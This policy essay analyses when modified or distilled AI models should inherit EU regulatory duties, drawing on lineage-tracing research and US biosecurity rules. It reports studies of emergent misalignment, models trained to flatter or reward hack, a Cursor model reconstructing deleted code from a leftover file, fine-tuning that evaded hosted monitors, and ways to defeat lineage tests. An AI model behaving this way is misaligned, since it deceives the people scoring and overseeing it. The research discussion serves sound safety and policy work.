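Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports a Cursor employee's statement that roughly a quarter of the training came from Kimi. If so, Cursor would have added about three times the original compute, or nine times the EU's threshold. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code followed by large-scale practice on programming tasks. The practice made the model more reliable and let it solve problems it had previously failed even with repeated attempts.

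Cursor might still argue that the EU's rule does not cover Composer 2, because a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) gives a model trained only on code as an example of one that could fall outside the rule for this reason. The argument would be weaker for Composer 2, which started from a broad model, but specialising a model can in principle take it out of the rules.

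### Changed behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got similar results by training models on bad advice in other fields.

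If each example was about 500 tokens long, the same training would take about 9×10^18 FLOP on Alder, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is common when the training data is bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found it in every model and field tested, with 17 to 35 per cent of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on good examples from the same fields rarely caused it. Inside the models, the bad data strengthened patterns linked to manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened those linked to refusals and empathy. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the training draws on a character the model has already learned, which would explain why so few examples are enough.

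In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour also varied by question, with some drawing much worse answers than others. The original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned version would answer it. Alder's developer might therefore be able to find some of the weak spots before releasing the weights.

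Training on harmless-looking data can change a model in unexpected ways. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird names changed the identity a model seemed to adopt. It also cites an objection by Minder and colleagues, who think narrow datasets don't realistically represent how developers train whole models, and recommend mixing in ordinary data. The objection matters less when a company adapts somebody else's model, because the company may well train it on a small, narrow dataset.

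Some behaviours need even less data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. About 20 examples, repeated ten times, were enough to make a model flatter its users. Teaching a model reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, took about 1,000 examples.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes unintended reward hacking that Cursor found while training a later model from the same version of Kimi. In one kind of exercise, the model had to rewrite code that Cursor had deleted. In one case, the model used a leftover file to reconstruct part of the missing code instead of working out the answer. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring the training.

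### The modifications on the EU's scale

| Modification | Main effect | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Betley's 6,000 code examples, if used on Alder | Broad misbehaviour, as in GPT-4o | 0.00003% |
| Virology fine-tune of Alder | Unknown until tested | 0.01% |
| Viral data restored to the protein model | Recovers the filtered ability | 0.25–0.42% |
| gpt-oss attacker with $1 million | Better at biology, little change in hacking | 12% |
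| R1-Zero's reasoning training | Much better at competition mathematics | About 20% |
| **EU threshold** | | **33%** |
| Composer 2 | Frontier-level programming | About 300% |

The compute used to modify a model is a tolerable guide to how much general ability the modifier can add, although the threshold is too high even for that. Compute is almost useless for predicting lost safeguards or changed behaviour. The gpt-oss attacker could use a share of the original training compute more than ten thousand times larger than Betley's training would use on Alder, and still add almost no hacking ability.

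A threshold this high also cannot catch specialist training. The virology company's compute is enough to train a model of Alder's size on about a billion tokens. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the company would need about 3.3 trillion tokens, which is surely far more text than people have ever written about viruses.

### Why the Commission still chose compute

In its April 2025 consultation, the AI Office called training compute an imperfect proxy but the best available for legal certainty, and considered benchmarks too immature to provide reliable criteria. Many small organisations would also have to check whether the rules applied to them, so the Office wanted a test they could easily perform.

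The office also assumed that no existing modification significantly changed systemic risk. The experiments suggest this was too confident, but a decent argument supports it for open weights. If anybody can remove Alder's refusals for a few dollars, Alder's developer should have accounted for that danger before release. Another company that removes them adds little to what an attacker could already do.

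The first proposal was much stricter. It would have presumed that anyone using more than about 3×10^21 FLOP to modify a model had ordinary provider duties, and that anyone using more than about 3×10^24 FLOP had systemic-risk duties if the original model carried systemic risk. The virology company would have been almost exactly at the lower limit. The final rule raised that limit for Alder more than 3,000-fold, which fits the European Commission's stated aim of letting the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens.

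That is a good reason to exempt the virology company from writing a copyright policy, but a much weaker reason to exempt it from checking whether its model can now help someone make a dangerous virus.

### Measuring the change itself

The main alternative is to compare how the two models behave. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two measures of the difference in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They leave it to policymakers to decide how large the difference must be for a modified model to count as new.

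The first compares broad abilities. Evaluators score both models in several areas and add up the differences, ignoring whether each score rose or fell:

distance = sum of |original score − modified score|

The areas come from a related study, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*. They are attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

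The second measure compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using the probability each model gives to every option. It corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answers with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

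The first measure is the wrong choice for safety, although Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer it because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth. Suppose Alder scores 4 in each of the four areas. The virology version may get the same scores, giving a distance of zero, even though it has learned a great deal about viruses. A compressed copy that loses half a point in every area has a distance of 2. The law could then treat the weaker copy as a new model but not the virology version.

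Removing a model's refusals could also leave the distance at zero, because gpt-oss-120b could lose them without losing its general abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of a model's tendencies, but leave that for future work.

The second measure is more promising because evaluators can choose the questions. A regulator could select some about dangerous biology, some that a safe model should refuse, and some everyday requests for advice. The regulator would have to consider the direction of any change as well as its size, since a model that gets better at refusing weapons questions has changed too. Written answers would need a different scoring method, because the measure works best on multiple-choice questions.

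Pacchiardi and colleagues do not reject simpler proxies such as compute, cost or the amount and variety of data. They want researchers to modify many models in controlled ways and check which proxies predict the change in behaviour. Until someone does that, little evidence supports the one-third figure. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model, which is a good argument for testing the fine-tuned model.

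### Which changes need a new assessment

A modification should prompt a new assessment when it could undo something the original assessment relied on. If a developer keeps its weights private and counts on refusals to make the model safe, it should retest the refusals whenever a customer fine-tunes the model. Alder's assessment should never have relied on refusals, although losing them still matters to the modified model's ordinary users.

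Training a model on data from a dangerous field, or on material that the original developer filtered out, should prompt a test for the particular danger involved, however little compute the training takes. Such a test is far less work than a full assessment.

Anyone who changes a model's weights and offers the result to others should also run a short automated check of refusals and general behaviour, preferably with questions supplied by the original developer. If a model misbehaves in 17 per cent of its answers, a check of 20 independent answers would miss the problem only about 2 per cent of the time. The check could easily miss a fault that is rare or appears only on unusual questions, so passing it should not count as proof of safety.

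Large training runs should still require a full assessment, but the threshold should be a few per cent of the original compute instead of a third. That would cover most reasoning training on the scale of R1-Zero's and exclude most ordinary fine-tuning. If the outputs stay the same, storing the weights in another format or moving them to different chips should not require a new test. Adding tools, as in case 4, needs a separate rule that applies to the whole system.

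## Whether descendants can be traced and their makers held to duties

Most of these checks depend on somebody knowing which model a company started from. The virology company knows it downloaded Alder, but its customers, or another company that fine-tunes its model again, may not. A lineage rule needs reliable records of descent, or a way to work out descent without them. It also needs someone with enough control over the model to carry out the duty.

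### Family trees with missing branches

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the documented relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Some families run to nearly 40 generations. One family starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants.

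Laufer and colleagues found that about a fifth of documented fine-tunes started from a model that was itself a fine-tune. But models at least two steps from the original account for only about 7 per cent of model downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A rule that stopped at direct children would therefore miss only a small share of downloads, although a dangerous model can do harm even if few people download it.

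These family trees include only the relationships that people chose to record. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of the site's models document no parent. Some of those were trained from scratch and have no parent, but a regulator could not tell which from an empty field.

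Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model and its risks. Where parent and child both had one, the child's was about half as long on average. About 30 per cent of derivative models had cards whose wording suggested that a program wrote them. If Alder's developer warned against training on virology data, somebody using a grandchild of Alder might never see the warning.

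For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. In each group, only about three in ten traced a model's history beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted took part, and those who did may care more than most about documentation.

Licence terms that impose duties are often lost in derivative models, even though licences are legally binding and supposed to travel with the model. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 parent-child links and found that in 15 per cent of them the child had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. When the licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no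 such restrictions.

More terms disappear when developers put models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 per cent of steps from a model to an application. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. The original terms still apply under a new label, but a company can hardly follow safety conditions it has never seen.

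### Finding a parent in the weights

Investigators can sometimes establish a model's descent without records. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test of whether two models were trained from the same starting weights. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, and the order of the thousands of small computing units in each layer has no meaning, so unit 500 in one model would resemble unit 500 in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order.

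The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If most units pair with the unit in the same position, the models almost certainly share weights. Zhu and colleagues express the strength of the match as a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between two unrelated models. They calculate a p-value for each layer and then combine them.

Among all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, a statistical test of whether two models are related identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. An investigator can choose the rate of false accusations in advance by setting the p-value cutoff. For example, a cutoff of one in a million will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a million.

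The relationship remained detectable after heavy retraining. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original training. An investigator could therefore trace a model that had passed the EU's one-third threshold.

Anyone can defeat the simple test by shuffling a model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged but destroys the ordering that the test relies on. Zhu and colleagues' sturdier version uses two sets of weights in each layer that apparently have to be shuffled together for the model to keep working. It matches the two models' units using each set separately and checks whether the matchings agree. This version also found every related pair, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can compare models of different sizes, and it traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the larger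 model from which Meta had cut them. However, it has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, and a determined evader might find a trick the researchers did not try.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a scanner that does this kind of check in around two minutes, sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. In a trial on 15 real models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. For a model merged from several parents, it can also estimate each parent's share.

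Those results are encouraging, but the trial was small. With no errors in 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 per cent. Checking all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face against the scanner's 37 reference models would take about 107 million comparisons, so even an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce roughly 1,000 false matches. A match from a scanner like this would be weak grounds for fining a company, though it would be a good reason to ask for the company's training records.

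A match also shows only that two models share ancestry, not which came first, as Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out about their own weight test in *Training Leaves Traces*. If two companies separately fine-tuned Alder, their models would match even though neither copied the other. A regulator would need release dates or training records to work out who owed what to whom.

### Parents that came to light later

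In June 2024, outsiders showed that the AI project Llama3-V had largely copied an existing open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Bin Adil and Aamir cite this as one of several cases in which someone with the right skills happened to investigate. Until the copying was exposed, a regulator relying on the project's own account would have attached any inherited duties to the wrong model family.

Cursor quietly built its commercial model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outsiders cannot identify a model's parent by testing its weights when the company keeps those weights private.

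A dispute about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE ended less clearly. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that patterns in the model's weights had a correlation of 0.927 with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party could rerun the numbers. If legal duties depended on a model's lineage, a regulator would need the power to obtain the weights and run several tests itself.

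When a company offers a model only as a service, investigators can compare the model's answers with those of a suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports more than 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall for a method of this kind. That is good enough for choosing whom to investigate, though up to one in ten of the descendants it identifies could be wrong and it could miss up to a fifth of the real ones.

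### When only the answers are passed on

Distillation is harder to trace because the new model, the student, is trained on the answers of another model, the teacher, without copying its weights. Those answers may include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. A company that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which conveys more information than the chosen word alone.

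Both Zhu and colleagues' test and Thakur and Khoury's classify a student trained from fresh random weights as unrelated to its teacher. That is correct for a test of shared weights, but it means the company in case 3 could pass any such test after teaching its model everything it wanted from Alder.

Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. It also became the subject of a serious dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach.

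American security agencies made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through proxy networks that hid who was sending the requests, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

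DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation in 2025, during the journal Nature's review of its R1 paper. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text. That reply does not settle Anthropic's later allegations about Claude, because it concerns OpenAI's models.

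The accusers are competitors of the accused companies or agencies of a rival government, so their claims call for caution. Records of fraudulent accounts can be good evidence that somebody collected answers, but they cannot show how much those answers improved a particular model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation. A regulator would need the teacher model's access logs and the student model's training data, but different companies hold them, often in different countries.

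The consequences can affect companies that did nothing wrong. If Anthropic's allegation is right and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, then Cursor's Composer 2 is partly a descendant of Claude, though a test of its weights would show only its descent from Kimi.

Case 3 would leave even less evidence than these campaigns. Alder has open weights, so the company can run it on its own computers and collect millions of answers without opening an account. Alder's developer would have no logs to examine, and the only records of the distillation would be the company's own.

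### What a shared base predicts

Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that building a model from another's weights carries different risks from training it on another's answers. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before the fine-tuning. In another version, the model that wrote the numbers had learned to give harmful advice, and some of its bad behaviour also passed to the model trained on them.

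The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also argue mathematically that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's answers on any subject will tend to move the student towards the teacher in other respects too.

If the company in case 3 trains a new model from scratch, traits hidden in unrelated data probably pose little risk. The new model can still gain dangerous abilities if the company trains it on answers about dangerous subjects. Hidden traits are a bigger concern when a company fine-tunes one copy of Alder on answers from another, because filtering out suspicious answers might not remove them.

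A shared base is therefore a good reason to check a model for its relatives' hidden flaws. If the model was trained on a stronger model's answers, there is also good reason to check it for the stronger model's abilities, whether or not the two share a base. A register that listed only the model whose weights a company had started from would leave out any models whose answers it had used for training.

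### What the developer can see and stop

How much Alder's developer could do about this depended on how it released the model. If it had kept the weights private, it could have monitored its customers and closed accounts. The table compares what it might have noticed that way with what a test of the weights could show after the open release.

| Case | Visible to the developer if it hosted Alder | Visible in the weights after open release |
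|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring tool | CVs passing through the service | An exact copy of Alder |
| 2. Virology fine-tune | The virology training data | Shared ancestry with Alder |
| 3. Distilled model | Large numbers of systematic questions | Nothing |
| 4. Agent with tools | Very long runs and requests to use tools | An exact copy of Alder |

The right-hand column assumes that an investigator can obtain each company's weights. The makers of the hiring tool and the agent sell a service, so they don't need to publish their weights.

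Hosting doesn't guarantee control either. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions, while evading checks on the training data and the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring also affects honest customers' privacy. If developers have to store conversations for long periods to show that they are complying, they will build up large collections of private data.

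When a model's weights are open, whoever modifies the model gains some of the control that the developer loses, because they can retrain it to fix any problem they notice.

### Duties on modifiers, on developers, or no new duties

Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with risky modifications. One is a law that places duties directly on modifiers, which would let a regulator act against the company that created the danger. Even light duties, such as registering a modified model or updating its documentation, would help the regulator learn who is modifying which models. But such a law would cover far more companies. Some small ones might leave the market, while others might ignore the rules because they expect nobody to check. There might also be too few experts to write thousands of good safety cases.

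Placing duties on the original developer keeps the number of regulated companies small. A law could require the developer to test likely modifications, vet customers before letting them fine-tune, and leave a safety margin for changes it cannot predict. It could also require extra checks on customers who want to fine-tune with more than, say, 10 per cent of the original training compute. Many large developers already do some of this.

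However, the regulator might then have no power over a modifier that ignores the developer's conditions. A developer could also use this gap to have a subsidiary do training that the law forbids the parent to do. And a developer responsible for other people's changes has a reason to prohibit harmless ones, which would strengthen its market position. For an open-weight model like Alder, this option mostly means testing before release.

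Legislators could also leave the law mostly unchanged, issue voluntary guidance, and clarify how existing liability rules apply to modifiers. Guidance is quick to produce and lets a government try out requirements before making them binding. Courts might also use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. Liability rules can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. But small companies may never read the guidance, and a victim would have to prove that a modifier was careless and that this caused the harm. If the model's history is missing, the victim may not know whom to sue.

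Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, covering modification risks in any rules for original developers, and watching for harm before deciding whether to regulate modifiers. They acknowledge that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, possibly because it is hard to link the harm to a modification. That possibility weakens the case for waiting, because a lack of documented cases is poor evidence that modifications are safe if nobody can tell which model caused an incident or where that model came from.

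They also sketch targeted duties for modifiers, which would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A modifier would be covered if it knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had another reason to believe the risk might be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on high-risk tasks, or heavy use of compute. A covered modifier would have to register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

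This is a better filter than compute alone, but it might still miss the virology company. The company used very little compute, did not know that it had weakened Alder's refusals, and would discover a gain in dangerous ability only by running a test. Whether the rule covered the company would then depend on whether it had received a warning about virology data. It might not have received one if it had downloaded Alder from someone who had rewritten the model card.

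### A register that buyers have to check

A public authority could keep the missing records itself. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) renews a 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for a national register of the most advanced models. A developer would have to disclose a model's size, training compute and data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. Registration would not require the model to pass any test, so Hadfield expects the burden to be modest.

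The most useful part of the proposal is how it would be enforced. Commercial buyers would also face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. A foreign developer would then have to register to find customers. The authority could also suspend a registration if it found a serious danger, which would quickly halt much of the model's commercial use.

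Suspension would work well for a hosted model, because the software could check the register each time a customer used it. It would work less well for Alder, because someone who wanted to misuse a downloaded copy would not check. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check before using downloaded weights for its own purposes, and considers current open-weight models too small to count as frontier models. But the original threshold was just above GPT-4, and Alder's training compute is slightly higher than common estimates for GPT-4's, so the question would matter for Alder.

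Hadfield's list of disclosures does not include a model's parents, because it is meant to show governments what is happening at the frontier. A register for tracing descendants would need to name every model whose weights the company had used and every model whose answers it had deliberately collected for training. An authority that learned of a hidden flaw in Alder could then require a check or repair of every model built on it, as in a vehicle recall, without suspending a potato laboratory's safe model.

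Hugging Face and similar sites could collect most of the entries by making the parent field compulsory. They could also scan new uploads for undeclared parents and ask the uploader to explain a match before taking any action. A scan takes a couple of minutes, so scanning uploads would take far less time than testing every model for dangerous abilities.

Entries about teachers would be much harder to verify. A regulator could compare a company's declaration with its training data, question its staff, and ask hosted developers for their logs. Most established companies would have a good reason to be honest, because a former employee might expose a false entry and the company would then face penalties. A small company that had distilled Alder on its own computers and deleted the training data could lie with little risk, so a regulator would still have to test a suspicious model directly, regardless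 of its entry.

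## What biological dual-use rules show about the three triggers

Biosecurity officials also face copies that keep a dangerous ability but lose the features that would identify them. A designer can rewrite a toxin's genetic sequence while trying to preserve what the toxin does, much as the company in case 3 copied Alder's answers without copying its weights. Biology has had rules for dual-use work, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, for much longer than AI has. Some of these rules depend on purpose, as a deployment trigger does. Others depend on an organism's identity and descent, as a lineage trigger does. Still others depend on what an experiment is likely to produce, which is biology's closest equivalent to a capability trigger.

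### A treaty that bans purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Under Article I, countries must never develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, for example with a vaccine.) The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

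The treaty covers agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production. Because it doesn't rely on a list of organisms, it already applies, without amendment, to a toxin designed with AI in 2026. The EU's list of high-risk AI uses is much less durable, since the Commission cannot add an area to it without new legislation.

The treaty also treats purpose differently from the EU's high-risk rules, which depend largely on what a provider says about its system. Under Article I, the type and quantity of an agent can be evidence against its owner's stated purpose. A laboratory can easily justify keeping a small sample of anthrax bacteria to test vaccines, but a government would struggle to justify growing tonnes of them.

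However, somebody has to check the quantities, and the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations over an inspection system collapsed in 2001.

A purpose can also change inside a lawful laboratory. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. The laboratory had a good reason to keep anthrax. As with the hiring tool in case 1, the anthrax could be repurposed without being changed, but here the person responsible had reason to hide the new purpose.

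### A list of organisms and their relatives

American law supplements the treaty with a list of "select agents", several dozen organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Congress first regulated shipments of them in 1996, the year after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress extended the rules to possession and use after the anthrax letters. A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent must register, accept inspections and have the FBI vet its staff, whatever the research is for. Officials review the list at least every two years.

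The regulations also use descent as a trigger, more carefully than any of the AI rules do. They cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or be used to make the toxic form of a listed toxin, but not all DNA from a listed organism. A genetically modified version of a listed organism stays on the list, however small the modification.

Laboratories can apply to have weakened strains, such as some of those used in vaccines, excluded from the list. Officials agree if the evidence shows that a strain no longer poses a severe threat. If anyone then manipulates the strain in a way that restores or increases its virulence, the rules apply again.

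This is a better version of inherited approval than the one in the EU's Code of Practice for AI. A descendant is treated as being as dangerous as its parent unless whoever wants an exemption produces evidence, and the exemption ends as soon as its basis no longer holds, without the Code's six-month grace period.

Officials have dealt with a biological version of model merging. The original SARS virus is a select agent, but the virus that causes Covid-19 is not. In 2021 the government listed certain deliberate hybrids of the two, so a lab can have duties for a hybrid even when only one of its parent viruses is listed.

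The list covers only organisms that someone has thought to add. It is also unclear whether it covers a listed toxin that has been redesigned by computer until little of the original sequence remains. A lawyer could call the result a modified version of the listed toxin or a new protein with the same effect. The AI Act raises much the same question about whether a modified model counts as a new model.

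### Rules about what an experiment might do

The 2012 US policy on "dual use research of concern" applied to federally funded work with any of 15 agents and toxins if researchers could reasonably expect the work to have at least one of seven effects. These included making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment and changing which species it infects. Reviewers then judged whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm.

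The policy applied only to research that involved a listed agent and had a worrying effect, so it spared a laboratory that just wanted to study how a listed bacterium feeds. But it did not cover dangerous changes to any agent outside the list of 15. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not on the list, so in 2014 the government used a separate measure to pause funding for some experiments on them and on influenza. In 2017 it replaced the pause with another review process.

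Researchers' expectations can also be wrong. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had altered a mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The virus killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not make people ill and was not on any weapons list. The scientists could have filled in a form honestly about the effects they expected and still missed the danger.

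The government merged and widened these policies in 2024. The new version covered all select agents and many other pathogens that laboratories handle under high containment, with a separate category for work that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

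### What followed the 2025 order

The replacement took more than 14 months. The White House approved the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but the select agent regulations and export controls remain in force.

| Policy | Agents covered | Effects that count | Consequence |
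|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2024 | Select agents and many other high-containment pathogens; separately, potential pandemic pathogens | Nine for the first group; a shorter list for the second | Review, stricter for the second group |
| 2026 | Any biological agent or toxin | Seven, close to those of 2012 | No federal funding; review in less certain cases |

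*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly.

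The wider scope covers dangers that don't descend from any existing organism, such as the mirror organisms named in the policy. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. A list of known pathogens could not include them, because nobody has made one.

Work that might produce one of the outcomes, but with less certainty, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. A researcher has to assess the work's risks and benefits with a committee at their institution, and a single independent government body then has to confirm that the work does not fall under the ban. An outcome that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

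The policy partly accounts for unexpected results and for researchers' reluctance to report them. Researchers must keep reassessing their work, and if they find that it may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and tell their funder within 24 hours. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said the policy did not apply. A researcher who fails to recognise or report an unexpected result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

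Part of the policy works like an entity trigger. The ban applies only to federal funding, but an institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research and file a yearly report on relevant privately funded projects. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to do the same. The government says it would need legislation to stop all such research.

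As of early December 2026, the July policy, including its outright ban, is the governing rule. But the 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system. The guidance was due by 17 November, and it is unclear whether every agency has met that deadline. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

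Many scientists think the policy covers too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which argues that shutting down such broadly defined research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

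The tuberculosis projects are fairly strong evidence for the critics. A rule about effects can cover an organism that nobody has listed, but researchers cannot tell from the organism's name whether the rule applies to them. The old list of 15 was badly incomplete, but a laboratory could check whether its organism was on it.

The policy hardly covers AI. It does not apply to purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agent, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. It applies once someone proposes to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the government will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. So the virology company in case 2 could train Alder on anything it liked, even with a federal grant, and the policy would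 apply only if the company proposed to make a dangerous design in a laboratory.

### Redesigned toxins at the DNA counter

To turn a design on a computer into an experiment, biologists usually order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups then began working out how to prevent misuse, and that by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software, which DNA companies adopted voluntarily.

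The software mostly works by comparing an order with a database of known sequences of concern. If the closest match belongs to a dangerous organism or toxin, it flags the order for a person to examine. This is a kind of lineage test, because two natural sequences that closely resemble each other usually have a common ancestor.

AI design breaks this link between resemblance and function. In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, used openly available AI models to generate thousands of altered versions of ricin, a plant toxin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Working with two large DNA companies, the scientists found that existing screening did not detect the altered sequences.

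The full study, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, appeared in Science in October 2025. Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues used three open-source models to generate 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Most of the original proteins were toxins, and a few came from viruses. Four developers of screening software then ran their tools on the variants.

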